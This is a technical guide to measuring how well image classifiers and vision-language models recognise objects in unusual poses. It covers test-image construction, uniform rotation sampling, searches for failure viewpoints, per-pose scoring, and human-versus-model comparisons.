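If no 3D model exists, a developer can reconstruct the object from photographs with a neural radiance field. This is a network trained on many photographs taken from known camera positions. It learns the density of each point in the scene and the colour of that point when seen from each direction. To draw a new view, a program combines the colours and densities along each pixel's line of sight.

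The result can look very realistic near the original camera positions. However, surfaces that the photographs don't show can't be reconstructed reliably, such as the underside of an object filmed by walking around it. The basic method also includes the shadows and highlights from the photographs in the reconstruction, so they turn with the object.

| Method | Cost | Control over one factor | Realism | Best use |
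|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to order | High per image | Rough | High | Estimating accuracy in use |
| Turntable | Low after set-up | Exact for yaw and camera height | High for small objects | Small goods and parts |
| Walk-around video | Low per object | Little | High | Large objects that stay upright |
| Existing photographs | Time to search and sort | None | High | Confirming failures found elsewhere |
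| Edited photographs | Very low | Exact, in-plane only | Fair, since the background turns too | A quick first test |
| Rendering | High per 3D model, then very low | Exact | Moderate | Finding which factor causes errors |
| Radiance field | Many photographs and some computing per object | Exact for the camera | High near the original views | Objects without a 3D model |

### Checks on the test images

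A developer can blame the pose for an error only if the model recognises the same object upright in the same medium. The ten networks that Ruiz and colleagues tested scored 81% to 87% on ImageNet but only 21% to 43% on the rendered dataset. Those figures alone don't reveal whether the poses or the artificial kitchen caused the errors. The researchers therefore counted only scenes that a network recognised in an easy reference view:

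conserved share = scenes recognised in both views / scenes recognised in the reference view

Suppose a model recognises 80 of 100 photographed objects when they are upright, and 40 of those 80 when they lie on their side. In renders, it recognises 30 objects when they are upright, and 15 of those 30 when they lie on their side. The drop is 40 objects in the photographs and 15 in the renders, but the conserved share is 50% in both, so pose has the same proportional effect in both media.

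The model will identify some upright objects correctly by luck, and it may get those wrong after any change to the image. Testing it on a second image of each upright object, lit by a different lamp, shows how often this happens. If the model still recognizes 90% of the objects it first got right under the new lamp, but only 50% when they have fallen over, pose accounts for about 40 of the 50 percentage points lost.

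Before testing, Abbas and Deny chose objects that ResNet-50 labelled correctly in more than 90% of images within 10° of upright. This guarantees high upright accuracy only for ResNet-50, so the upright accuracy of every other model needs to be measured separately.

*Objaverse* tested ResNet-50 without the check. It rendered each object in 12 random orientations, and ResNet-50 labelled 21.4% of the images correctly. ResNet-50 recognised only 43.9% of the objects in at least one view. It may have missed the other 56% because of the poses, the quality of the 3D models or labels that didn't fit. For the objects it recognised at least once, it labelled about 49% of the views correctly, which is a better but still rough indication of the effect of pose.

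The background must not reveal what the object is. According to *PeRFception* (2022), a classifier trained on Common Objects in 3D often focused on the background instead of the object in outdoor scenes. The simplest precaution is to show every object in every pose against the same set of backgrounds. The developer should also run the model on the backgrounds alone. If it outputs "forklift" for an empty loading bay, correct answers for forklifts in that bay are not evidence that it recognizes forklifts. A background can also make recognition harder, since an overturned object in an upright room is an unusual combination. Including a plain background helps separate this effect from the effect of pose.

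Vision-language models can also guess answers from the wording of a question. Saxena and colleagues measured this by removing the images. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with images and about 40% without. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder academic questions, it scored 31.5% with images and about 24% without. The images added only about seven points on MMMU-Pro, so even a model that couldn't recognize rotated objects would lose little accuracy there.

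People must be able to name the object. In a pilot study by Barbu and colleagues, seven people named the objects in ObjectNet pictures correctly about 95% of the time. The pictures they consistently got wrong showed odd examples of a category or viewpoints that hid the object's shape. Borji's examples include objects that people can identify only by reading the packaging. A developer should show the images to several people, decide beforehand which synonyms count as correct, and separately report the images that people can't name. If such views occur in use, deleting those images would hide a real limit of the product.

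Finally, the objects must be new to the model. The developer should hold out whole objects rather than individual images, because otherwise photographs of the same mug can end up in both the training and test sets. For models trained on billions of web images, a public test set may already be in the training data. Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet image so that people could search for copies, but this only helps those who can search the training data. Photographing newly bought objects and keeping the photographs private is safer.

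### A test for a warehouse camera

Suppose a company wants to sell a camera that recognises goods that have fallen into an aisle, so that staff know whether to bring a broom or call a chemical-spill team. The camera hangs 4 m above the floor and must distinguish 20 categories, such as cartons, sacks, bottles and drums. The figures in this example are invented.

The first step is to check whether the task is possible. With a 70° lens and an image 1,920 pixels wide, an object 20 cm across spans about 55 pixels at 5 m but only 23 pixels at 12 m. If people can't name a fallen bottle that is 23 pixels across, the company should shorten the range or buy a better camera before it tests the model.

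| Factor | Range in use | How the test covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Resting pose | However the goods land | Six falls per object from shelves 0.5 to 2 m high, plus two upright placements |
| Distance | 5 to 12 m | Cameras at 5, 8 and 12 m |
| Camera elevation | 53° to 19°, depending on distance | The same three cameras |
| Lighting | Daylight, lamps, emergency lights | Chosen at random for each placement |
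| Floor and surroundings | Bare concrete, painted lines, pallets, other goods | Chosen at random for each placement |
| Occlusion | Up to half of the object hidden | Chosen at random for each placement |
| Damage | Intact, dented, burst | Recorded after each fall |

Pushing goods off a shelf produces each resting pose about as often as a real fall would, so the average score estimates accuracy in use. Rare poses, such as a carton leaning on one edge against a rack, may never occur in six falls, so the testers should set them up by hand and report those results separately.

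The test needs 15 new objects per category, of different brands and sizes, or 300 in total. Photographing each object in eight placements with three cameras gives 7,200 photographs, of which 5,400 show fallen goods and 1,800 show upright goods as a check. At ObjectNet's pace of 1.5 minutes per placement, the work would take 60 hours, plus cleanup time.

The number of objects matters more than the number of photographs, because a model that fails on one picture of a sack will probably fail on others of the same sack. If the correlation between results for the same object is 0.3, the 18 fallen views of each object carry about as much information as three independent images (18/(1 + 17 × 0.3) = 2.95), so the 5,400 photographs are equivalent to about 885 independent ones. At an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is then about 2.6 points. Doubling the number of falls would reduce it only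 to about 2.5 points, while doubling the number of objects would reduce it to 1.9. A single category of 15 objects has a margin of about 12 points, so dangerous categories such as chemical drums need many more objects.

Photographs are the right medium for the main test because the goods are cheap and easy to drop, and the company needs an accuracy figure that applies to its own camera. To check whether people can name the goods, the company could show a tenth of the images of fallen goods to three people each. At ten seconds per answer, this takes four and a half hours.

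The photographs can't separate the effects of distance and camera elevation angle, because both change together when the camera's height is fixed. To separate them, the company could scan 60 of the objects and render each in six resting poses. For each pose, it would vary one factor at a time, using 24 yaw angles, 10 distances, 10 lighting levels and 9 levels of occlusion, for a total of 19,080 images. Rendering also allows tests with burst chemical drums, which would be unsafe to stage for photographs. The company should use the renders to find the causes of errors and the photographs to decide whether the camera is fit for sale.

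## Sampling poses, searching for failures and scoring the results

Once developers can make test images, they must decide which poses to include. Testing poses at regular steps on a grid maps where the model works. Random sampling estimates how often the model fails. Search looks for the worst case by using the model's earlier answers to choose each new pose. These methods can give very different impressions of the same model, so testers should report how they chose the poses.

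### Mapping accuracy with a grid

A grid is easiest to read when only one or two factors vary. Alcorn and colleagues mapped Inception-v3's answers for 15 four-wheeled vehicles over pitch and roll, keeping position, distance and yaw fixed. The network mislabelled all 15 vehicles in 83% of the sampled poses. This overlap would not be visible in a single accuracy figure.

The number of images grows quickly with the number of factors. Steps of 15° in yaw, pitch and roll give 24 × 13 × 24 = 7,488 poses for one object at one distance. Ten values for each of the six pose numbers give a million poses.

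Equal steps in the angles also cover some orientations more densely than others. For example, the 576 grid points with the object pointing straight up describe only 24 different orientations, and so do the 576 with it pointing straight down. A plain average over the grid therefore counts these orientations far too often. An average that weights each result by the cosine of its pitch largely corrects this.

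A grid can miss failures between its points, so a map without failures shows only that the model passed at the grid points. In the Alcorn study's one-factor tests, the smallest yaw change that caused an error was typically about 10°, less than one step of a 15° grid. Ruiz and colleagues found that some objects were very hard to recognise within small ranges of rotation.

### Drawing orientations evenly

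To estimate a failure rate over all orientations, a developer needs to sample every orientation with equal probability. Drawing yaw, pitch and roll evenly, as Alcorn and colleagues did, produces too many poses near straight up and straight down, just as drawing latitudes evenly crowds points near the poles of a globe.

For an object that should be upright, pitch and roll both fall within 10° of upright in 0.62% of such draws, instead of the correct 0.96%. Poses within 10° of standing on the nose or tail make up 11.1% of the draws, instead of 1.5%. A model that does well on upright objects and badly on those standing on the nose or tail will therefore get too low a score.

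A correct method uses quaternions, which describe a rotation with four numbers instead of three angles:

1. Draw four numbers independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Divide each by the square root of the sum of their squares.
3. Call the results a, b, c and d. They describe a turn of 2 × arccos(a) about the axis that points in the direction (b, c, d).

If the four draws are 1, −1, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 4, so step 2 divides each by 2. The result is a turn of 2 × arccos(0.5) = 120° about the axis (−1, 1, 1). The method works because the joint probability of four independent normal draws depends only on the sum of their squares, so no direction in the four-dimensional space is more likely than another.

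A developer who prefers angles can draw yaw and roll uniformly from the full circle, draw a number u uniformly between −1 and 1, and set the pitch to arcsin(u). This is convenient for limited ranges, such as pitches between −30° and 30°, where u runs from −0.5 to 0.5.

Either program is easy to check. Of 100,000 draws, about 960 should have pitch and roll within 10° of upright, whereas drawing all three angles evenly would give about 620. (When counting, an object with pitch and roll both near 180° is upright too.)

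Madan and colleagues used a three-number version of the normal-distribution method to spread camera positions evenly around each object, but they chose the camera's "up" direction by drawing a point evenly from a cube. This makes a direction toward a corner 5.2 times as likely as one toward the middle of a face, because the cube extends farther toward its corners. The effect on their images was probably smaller, since only the part of the "up" direction at right angles to the line of sight changes the picture.

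If some orientations are more common in use than others, the developer should draw poses at their deployment frequencies instead.

### What a random sample can miss

Suppose a model fails in a region that fills 1% of the pose range. The chance that 300 independent random poses all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the developer will probably draw at least one pose from the region. But the sample contains only three such poses on average, and three errors among 300 images look like ordinary mistakes, so the developer may not notice the region. It takes about 1,000 images to get ten from the region, and more if several factors vary and the developer has to work out which one matters.

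Random sampling can miss large errors that occur only in small regions. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) compared random sampling with search on networks trained on computer-generated scenes. One task was to estimate which way each point on a curved surface faces. For networks trained on scenes sampled uniformly, the median error was 0.89°. The largest error in 65,536 new random scenes averaged 5.53°, while the largest error found by search averaged 43.4°. On a second task, estimating the positions of a person's joints, the largest error was 114 mm in the random scenes and 569 mm with search.

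The search tried two million scenes per network, plus the worst scenes found for other networks, while the random sample had only 65,536 scenes. A random sample as large as the search would have found larger errors too. Still, for any one network, the smaller sample lets us be 95% confident that scenes worse than the worst one sampled make up less than 3/65,536 of the range, or about 0.005%. Whether such rare errors matter depends on how many images the product will process and how serious one error would be.

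### Random search and gradients

Alcorn and colleagues searched for the pose w that maximised the probability of a chosen wrong label t, f_t(R(w)). They targeted specific labels because most random poses already produced some error, so finding just any error would have been too easy. For each of their 30 objects, they used the 50 most common wrong labels, ran 50 trials per label, and compared three search methods.

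Every trial began with 300 random poses, ten at each of 30 distances. Random search then drew new poses from the range between the two distances where the wrong label had its highest probabilities. The other two methods started from the best of the 300 poses and adjusted it step by step.

The second method estimated the gradient, the direction in which the pose should change to make the wrong label more likely. It did this with finite differences, which means moving one parameter slightly each way and comparing the losses:

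slope = (loss at w + h/2 − loss at w − h/2) / h

Alcorn and colleagues set h to 0.001. They replaced each angle with its sine and cosine so that 359° and 1° counted as close together. This gave nine parameters.

The third method calculated the gradient through the renderer itself. An ordinary renderer shows one triangle at each pixel, so the pixel's colour jumps when a triangle's edge crosses it, and the jump gives no useful gradient. A differentiable renderer makes the colour change gradually instead.

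| Method | Median share of trials that reached the chosen label | Median highest probability of that label |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The 32% is not directly comparable with the other two figures because the differentiable renderer drew the objects with different lighting and surface detail. Alcorn and colleagues still considered the renderer's gradients noisier. Madan and colleagues also had trouble finding errors with gradients from a differentiable renderer, and they attributed this to the small number of parameters in their scenes.

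The comparison between the first two methods also favours finite differences. Each method had 100 steps, but a finite-difference step needs 18 images, two for each of the nine parameters, which makes 1,800 per trial. Random search used one new image per step. With equal numbers of images, the gap between 78% and 92% might have been smaller. Random sampling had also already produced the chosen labels often, so none of the rates applies to an arbitrary label.

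Random search is a sensible first attempt because it needs no tuning, and its poses can also serve as a random sample if they come from the full range. More elaborate methods are worth the effort when random poses rarely cause errors.

### Evolutionary search

Madan and colleagues tested networks on views from the same range as their training images, where errors were less common. Their program, CMA-Search, is an evolutionary search, which keeps the most promising candidates and varies them. It works as follows:

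1. Start with a view that the network labels correctly.
2. Draw a group of new camera settings from a normal distribution centred on that view, and render an image for each.
3. Stop if the network mislabels any of them.
4. Otherwise, pick the settings that gave the correct label the lowest probability. Move the centre of the distribution toward them and stretch it in the directions that lowered the probability most.
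5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, up to 15 times.

This method needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on a model whose internal parameters are secret. It kept every view within the training range.

The attack rate is the share of correctly labelled starting views from which the search finds an error. For ResNet18 it was 71% when the search moved the camera and 42% when it changed only the lights. For three vision transformers, a newer type of network, it was 85% to 86% when the search moved the camera.

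An attack rate can distinguish between networks that have nearly the same accuracy. Two ResNet18 networks, one pretrained on other images and one not, labelled 76% and 75% of random views of the training objects correctly, but their attack rates were 58% and 71%. With about 200 starting views per network, the difference in attack rates is probably not due to chance. The pretrained network had fewer errors close to the views it recognised, which matters when the camera shakes or the object moves.

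Neither figure can replace the other. A starting view counts towards the attack rate if there is even one error near it, so a rate of 71% does not mean that the network mislabels 71% of views.

### Searching for a range of bad viewpoints

A search for one worst pose can return a view that nobody can reproduce. The error may disappear when a real camera is half a degree off, or it may come from a flaw in the 3D model. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) therefore searches for a distribution of viewpoints in which most samples cause an error. It uses neural radiance fields, so the method also suits real objects.

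The distribution p has a centre and a spread for each of the six camera parameters. The program adjusts both to maximise

average loss over p + λ × entropy of p

Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term. Without this term, the distribution would tend to shrink to the single viewpoint with the highest loss.

Calculating gradients through the radiance field would take over 300 GB of graphics memory for one image of 400 by 400 pixels. The program instead draws 50 viewpoints, measures the loss at each, and moves the centre toward those with high losses. It repeats this 100 times, which takes 5,000 images per object.

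Dong and colleagues tested the method on reconstructions of 100 3D models and limited the camera to ranges in which people should still recognise the objects. ResNet-50 mislabelled about 19% of the images used to build the reconstructions, 54% of images from random viewpoints within the permitted ranges, and 89% of images from the viewpoint distributions that the search found. The three tests used the same network and objects and differed only in how the researchers chose the viewpoints.

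The entropy term helped most when the researchers tested the original objects instead of the reconstructions. They rendered the original 3D model from the viewpoint at the centre of each distribution. A vision transformer mislabelled 88% of these images with the entropy term and 77% without it. For ResNet-50 the figures were 91% and 87%, a difference of only four objects.

A distribution with one centre can describe only one region of poses where a model fails. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, mapped ResNet-50's loss over the camera's yaw and pitch and found several separate peaks. Their method, GMVFool, uses a mixture of distributions with different centres, so one search can find more than one such region.

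Both groups turned their viewpoints into public test sets. Dong and colleagues ran 40 classifiers on theirs, ImageNet-V, and found a large drop in accuracy. Ruan and colleagues' ImageNet-V+ has nearly 100,000 images, about ten times as many as ImageNet-V. These sets are useful for comparing classifiers, but the scores do not estimate accuracy in use, because the researchers chose the viewpoints that caused errors.

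### From a found failure to a failure rate

One confirmed failure proves that the model has a weakness, but it is almost no evidence of how common the weakness is, because the search was designed to steer toward failures. If a search tests a million images and finds one error, the region of poses that cause the error could fill half of the pose range or a millionth of it.

To measure the size of the failure region, the developer can test the model on random poses around the failure. If rotations are uniformly distributed, the share of all orientations within an angle θ of a given one is (θ − sin θ)/π, with θ in radians. For 30°, this is 0.75%. If the model fails on 40% of random orientations within 30° of the failure, the region contains at least 0.4 × 0.75% = 0.3% of all orientations. The total share of failing orientations may be higher, since the region may extend beyond 30° and there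 may be other failure regions. To estimate how often these failures would occur in deployment, the developer replaces the 0.75% with the share of deployment images that show the object within 30° of the failure.

Failures found by searching should also stay out of the random sample. If 50 of 1,000 random images are errors, the estimated error rate is 5%. Adding 100 failures from a search would raise the estimate to 150/1,100, or 14%, although the model is the same.

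Some of the failures a search finds don't reflect a weakness in the model. An unrestricted search can hide a mug behind a box or turn a painting edge-on, because removing the visual evidence raises the loss. Nugent and Deng designed their scenes to be solvable and limited how much of an object others could cover. Images found by a search also need the same human check as any other test images.

A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the model is safe. In Nugent and Deng's most complex task, which had 69 parameters, testing networks on the worst scenes found for other networks raised some networks' worst error to 2.65 times what their own search had found. Several searches from different starting points are therefore better than one, and a failure found in one model is worth testing on others.

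Search is also useful for models whose typical errors are small. Nugent and Deng searched for artificial scenes that cause large errors in two models. SAM 3 marks the pixels belonging to an object named in words, and SAM 3D Body estimates a person's pose from an image. SAM 3's worst error at marking chairs was more than 270 times its median error, and SAM 3D Body put joints over a metre from their true positions. The models had not trained on such scenes, but their typical errors on them were far smaller, so the artificial look alone can't explain the worst errors.

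### Scoring by pose

The basic result of a test is the accuracy in each pose bin, together with the number of images and the number of different objects. Other scores are calculated from these numbers. The table shows invented results for the dishwashing robot, with the same mugs in every bin.

| Pose of the mug | Share in use | Accuracy | Drop from upright | Errors per 1,000 mugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
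| Upright | 60% | 95% | – | 30 |
| On its side | 25% | 70% | 25 points | 75 |
| Upside down | 12% | 60% | 35 points | 48 |
| Mouth toward the camera | 3% | 20% | 75 points | 24 |

The drop in accuracy from upright poses separates the effect of pose from the general difficulty of the mugs and images. The model is least reliable in the worst bin, where the mug's mouth points toward the camera and accuracy is 20%. But most of the robot's errors come from other poses, and a developer who wants fewer errors overall would start with mugs on their side, which cause the most. If a mug with its mouth toward the camera is likely to break, the developer might work on the worst bin first.

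Weighting each bin's accuracy by how often the robot sees poses in that bin gives an overall accuracy of 82.3%. The unweighted average of the four bins is 61%, which would be right only if the robot saw poses from each bin equally often.

The weights given to usual and unusual poses can affect overall accuracy more than the choice of model does. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on usual poses and 20% accurate on unusual ones. If 3% of the images it receives in use show unusual poses, its overall accuracy is 0.97 × 95% + 0.03 × 20% = 92.8%. If 40% do, it is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20% = 65%. A developer who doesn't know the share of unusual poses can calculate the largest share that keeps accuracy acceptable. For this model to be at least 90% accurate, unusual poses must make up no more than (95 − 90)/(95 − 20), or about 6.7%, of the images.

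Testing a fixed number of images in each bin and applying the weights afterwards is usually best. Of 10,000 evenly drawn orientations, only about 96 would be within 10° of upright. If nearly all the objects in use are upright, the estimate would depend almost entirely on those 96 images.

The bin with the lowest accuracy needs a second test, because chance alone makes one bin look bad. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 bins, and each bin has 50 independent images, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 69%. Testing the model on new images of new objects in that bin will show whether the weakness is real.

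### Comparing each object with itself

Paired counterfactual scoring changes one factor and counts the correct answers that stay correct. Ruiz and colleagues' conserved share, introduced earlier as a check on rendered images, is one form of it.

Suppose a developer photographs 100 objects both upright and lying down, with these invented results:

| | Correct lying down | Wrong lying down |
|---|---|---|
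| Correct upright | 70 | 15 |
| Wrong upright | 5 | 10 |

Accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, and the conserved share is 70/85, or 82%. The conserved share leaves out the five objects that the model recognised only when they were lying down, so the developer should report them as well.

Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. With 100 objects in one pose and 100 different objects in the other, the 95% margin of error on the ten-point drop would be about 11 points, so the drop could be due to chance. With the same objects in both poses, the margin is about 8.5 points. The 80 objects with the same result in both poses don't affect the difference, which comes from the 15 that got worse and the 5 that got better. If pose had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

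Ruiz and colleagues tested the effect of camera height, using a view from 45° above the horizontal as the reference. Accuracy dropped sharply when the camera was level with the object or directly overhead. The best of their ten networks kept about 73% of its correct answers in the overhead view. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five, so the share would probably be lower if only first choices counted.

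The conserved share depends on the reference view and on which scenes the model recognises there. A weak model may recognise only the easiest 40 of 100 scenes in the reference view and still recognise 36 of them in the new pose, a conserved share of 90%. A stronger model may recognise 90 scenes and still recognise 72 of them, a share of 80%, although it is better in both views. To compare two models, a developer should also calculate the share on the scenes that both recognise in the reference view.

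Changing one setting in a renderer can change more than one thing in the image. When Ruiz and colleagues moved the camera around an object in their virtual kitchen, light from a window fell on the visible side in some views and on the hidden side in others. So they ran a second test in which the camera and lights stayed still and the object turned. The difference between their two families of networks was smaller in this test, which suggests that lighting had caused part of the difference in the first.

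## Comparing models with people and with larger models

Inception-v3 was trained on about 1.2 million photographs, and some later models on thousands of times as many. Larger training sets have made models much better at recognising rotated objects, but most models that researchers have compared with people still do worse than people do. A human baseline, the score of people on the same images, helps a developer judge how many of the remaining errors a better model could avoid.

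### What larger training sets changed

Abbas and Deny ran 38 image classifiers on ObjectPose, a set of rendered images of 17 objects, including a forklift, a tank and a rocking chair. A program rotated each object through three full turns, each about a single axis, in steps of 2°. It drew every pose against three backgrounds, giving 17 × 3 × 180 × 3 = 27,540 images. For comparison, the researchers used the 1,683 images in which the object is within 10° of upright.

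Accuracy was on average 29.5 percentage points lower on the rotated objects than on the upright ones, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points. Networks trained only on the standard ImageNet collection did badly, those trained on a 14-million-image version did better, and the best were trained on 300 million images or more. The type of network and the training objective made little difference.

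One likely reason is that a larger collection contains more examples of rare poses. Suppose one forklift photograph in 10,000 shows the forklift on its side. ImageNet has about 1,300 photographs per category, so it probably contains no such picture. A collection with 300,000 forklift photographs would contain about 30, which gives the network some examples to learn from even though their share of the collection is just as small.

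More images were not enough by themselves, though. The best network, EfficientNet-L2, had 480 million parameters. A version with 66 million parameters, trained on the same 300 million images by the same method, did only about as well as many networks with much smaller training sets. Networks from another family, SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion images but did not beat EfficientNet-L2. Abbas and Deny point out that EfficientNet-L2's training also rotated and sheared the images, while SWAG's only cropped and flipped them. The networks differed in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

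CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, did worse than the other networks with very large training sets, perhaps because it wasn't trained further on ImageNet's labels. CLIP picks the label whose description best matches the image, so the researchers tried adding words such as "upside-down" to the descriptions. This slightly raised its accuracy on rotated objects but lowered it on upright ones, so a developer who doesn't know an object's pose in advance can't rely on such wording.

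### Rotations that remained difficult

Accuracy was lowest when objects had turned 90° out of the image plane. A half turn may be easier because it often roughly preserves the object's outline. At 90°, EfficientNet-L2 mistook a tank for a shield and a cannon for a harp or a guillotine. But in a separate test of 100 poses that combined two rotations, the model labelled the forklift correctly every time. So although its accuracy dropped by 14.5 points on average, the drop varied widely between objects.

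For most networks, in-plane rotation was only slightly easier than out-of-plane rotation. Weaker networks did better when the object turned in front of an upright background than when the whole picture turned, probably because they recognised features of the background. The strongest networks did better when the whole picture turned. Testing a strong network on rotated photographs can therefore overstate how reliably it would recognise an overturned object in an upright room.

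Combining changes made the task harder for every network. Rotating an object about all three axes lowered accuracy by 6 to 16.5 points more than rotating it about one. When the researchers also shrank the object by a random amount, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points from its upright level, and the best network was right only 75% of the time.

For most networks, the combined result was close to the product of two separate success rates:

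accuracy with both changes = accuracy with rotation alone × accuracy with shrinking alone

Suppose a network recognises 80% of rotated objects and 70% of shrunken ones (invented figures). The rule predicts 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% for objects that are both rotated and shrunken. We would expect this if the two changes caused errors independently. If every object that failed when rotated also failed when shrunken, the network would still recognise 70%.

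Abbas and Deny checked the rule only for rotation and size. If it also holds for more factors, a network that is 90% accurate under each of six separate changes would be only about 53% accurate (0.9⁶) under all six together. A developer who tested one factor at a time would never see a score below 90%.

The average drop on the walk-around videos of Common Objects in 3D was only 5.2 points, and four networks with very large training sets showed almost no drop. Two of the four were versions of CLIP, which did much worse on ObjectPose.

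### A test that people took too

Some of the errors on ObjectPose may be unavoidable. EfficientNet-L2 mistook a hammerhead shark for a tiger shark in poses that hid the shape of its head, and a person could easily make the same mistake. Abbas and Deny had no human scores, so they could not tell how common such images were. Ollikka and Abbas later made a new test and gave it to 24 people, five vision-only networks and seven vision-language models.

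The researchers rendered 51 objects without a background, each in 180 random orientations, and ran EfficientNet-L2 on the images. For each object, they kept one upright view, one rotated view that the network labelled correctly and one that it mislabelled. The network made no errors on six of the objects, so the test has 147 images instead of 153.

Each image came with two possible labels, the correct one and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet-L2's answers. For example, people had to decide whether a picture showed a stretcher or a matchstick. Half the participants saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds. Flickering noise then interrupted further visual processing. Everyone later saw the same images again without a time limit and took about two seconds per answer. Seeing the images earlier may have helped, but the researchers expected little effect because the untimed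 task was so easy.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
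| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With enough time, people did as well on rotated objects as on upright ones, while the vision-only networks lost more than 30 points. The networks had recognised nearly all the upright renders, so the artificial look of the images can't explain the loss.

### Images chosen with a network's errors

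About half of the rotated images were chosen because a neural network had failed on them. Networks often share errors, so this selection put the other networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and Abbas therefore also compared people and networks on only the rotated images that EfficientNet-L2 had labelled correctly. People scored nearly 100%, while the five networks averaged 80.0% and the best scored 82%. Since these images should, if anything, favour networks, the selection can't account for the whole gap.

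The choice of images affects the size of the gap. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the images that EfficientNet-L2 had labelled correctly and 54.2% on those it had mislabelled, and the 67.1% in the table weights the two halves equally. Ollikka and Abbas cite a failure rate of 14.5% for EfficientNet-L2 on random poses. Weighting the halves by that rate gives the networks an average of 0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2% = 76%. This is a better estimate of their accuracy on random poses in the same two-choice test, though the 14.5% comes from ObjectPose, where objects turned about only one axis at a time.

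The two-choice format makes all the scores look better than they would in use, because guessing gives 50%. If a viewer knows the answer for a share k of the images and guesses on the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

so k = 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers, and 67.1% to knowing only 34%. For people with unlimited time, k is about 98%. This correction is rough for the networks because the wrong labels came from a similar network and may have been especially tempting to them.

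The labels may also have helped people directly, since someone puzzled by a shape can look again and ask whether it could be a stretcher. The vision-only networks can't reconsider an image in this way. People and robots wouldn't normally have two labels to choose from at work, and the 98.9% doesn't measure how many of the objects people could name without them.

### What people gain from more time

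People who saw a rotated object for only 40 milliseconds did about as well as the vision-only networks. With 150 milliseconds, they already did much better, at 88.4% accuracy. People needed less time for upright objects, and 150 milliseconds was enough for them to reach their full accuracy.

One possible explanation is that the flickering noise interrupts signals passing back from later to earlier stages of visual processing in the brain. Another is that the brain needs time to gather enough evidence from a difficult image. Ollikka and Abbas could not separate these explanations. An ordinary image classifier passes each picture through its layers once, so it spends no more time on a difficult pose than on an easy one.

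Even at similar accuracy, people and networks made different mistakes. The researchers measured this with error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that two viewers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two viewers count as agreeing on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 70% of the time, independently of the other, both would be right on 49% of images and both wrong on 9%, so they would be expected to agree on 58%. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.5.

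The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with those of people who had 40 milliseconds to view each image. All the networks chose "matchstick" for a stretcher, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people got it right. People had more trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade. The researchers suspect that networks rely more on small details and people more on overall structure, but they did not vary details and structure separately.

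A second network of the same kind is therefore a poor check on the first. A person is more likely to catch the first network's errors, especially with a second or two to look rather than just a glance.

### Vision-language models from 2024

The accuracy of the seven vision-language models spanned almost the whole range from guessing to human level. Gemini 1.5 Flash was close to people on rotated objects, with the equivalent of about two wrong answers. GPT-4o did much better than the vision-only networks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse than those networks. A model's overall reputation is therefore a poor guide to how well it will recognize objects in unusual poses.

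Small differences between these scores mean little because the test has only 96 rotated images and the wording of the question affected the results. On the images that EfficientNet-L2 had mislabelled, a different prompt lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%. Any answer other than the two labels also counted as wrong, which may help explain why Claude 3 Opus scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

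It is unclear why Gemini did so well. It may have used the two labels to reconsider the image, as people can, or its training data may have included more rotated objects. Ollikka and Abbas also suggest that the training data may have included the test objects themselves, because the 3D models were available online.

### Views that hide the shape

Michalkiewicz and colleagues sorted unstable views into uncommon orientations and accidental viewpoints that hide an object's shape. They compared how well nine vision models recognise objects in each.

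The researchers checked how much information the features still contained by training one extra layer to name objects from them, then testing that layer on objects left out of its training. The table shows accuracy on frames from Common Objects in 3D for four of the nine models.

| Model | Stable views | Uncommon views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 99.9% | 99.1% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 98.8% | 95.2% | 77.5% |
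| DINOv2 | 98.9% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| DeiT III | 96.1% | 74.6% | 73.5% |

The loss on uncommon views ranged from less than one point for SigLIP to more than 21 for DeiT III. SigLIP and CLIP were trained on very large web collections, and DeiT III on ImageNet. But training set size can't be the only reason for the difference, because DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images and still lost 15 points. On accidental views, all four models lost between 18 and 23 points.

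We would expect this pattern if uncommon views depend on a model's training and accidental views depend mostly on geometry. The models' classifications also fit this explanation. On average, two models agreed on 52% of the views that either one classed as accidental, compared with 12% for uncommon views.

The separation was imperfect. A person labelled rendered products as accidental or not, and the models' clusters matched those labels 78% of the time on average. In the videos, some "accidental" views were frames in which something else blocked the object, and some "uncommon" ones were blurred. Each model also had its own set of unstable views, so the columns don't compare the models on identical images.

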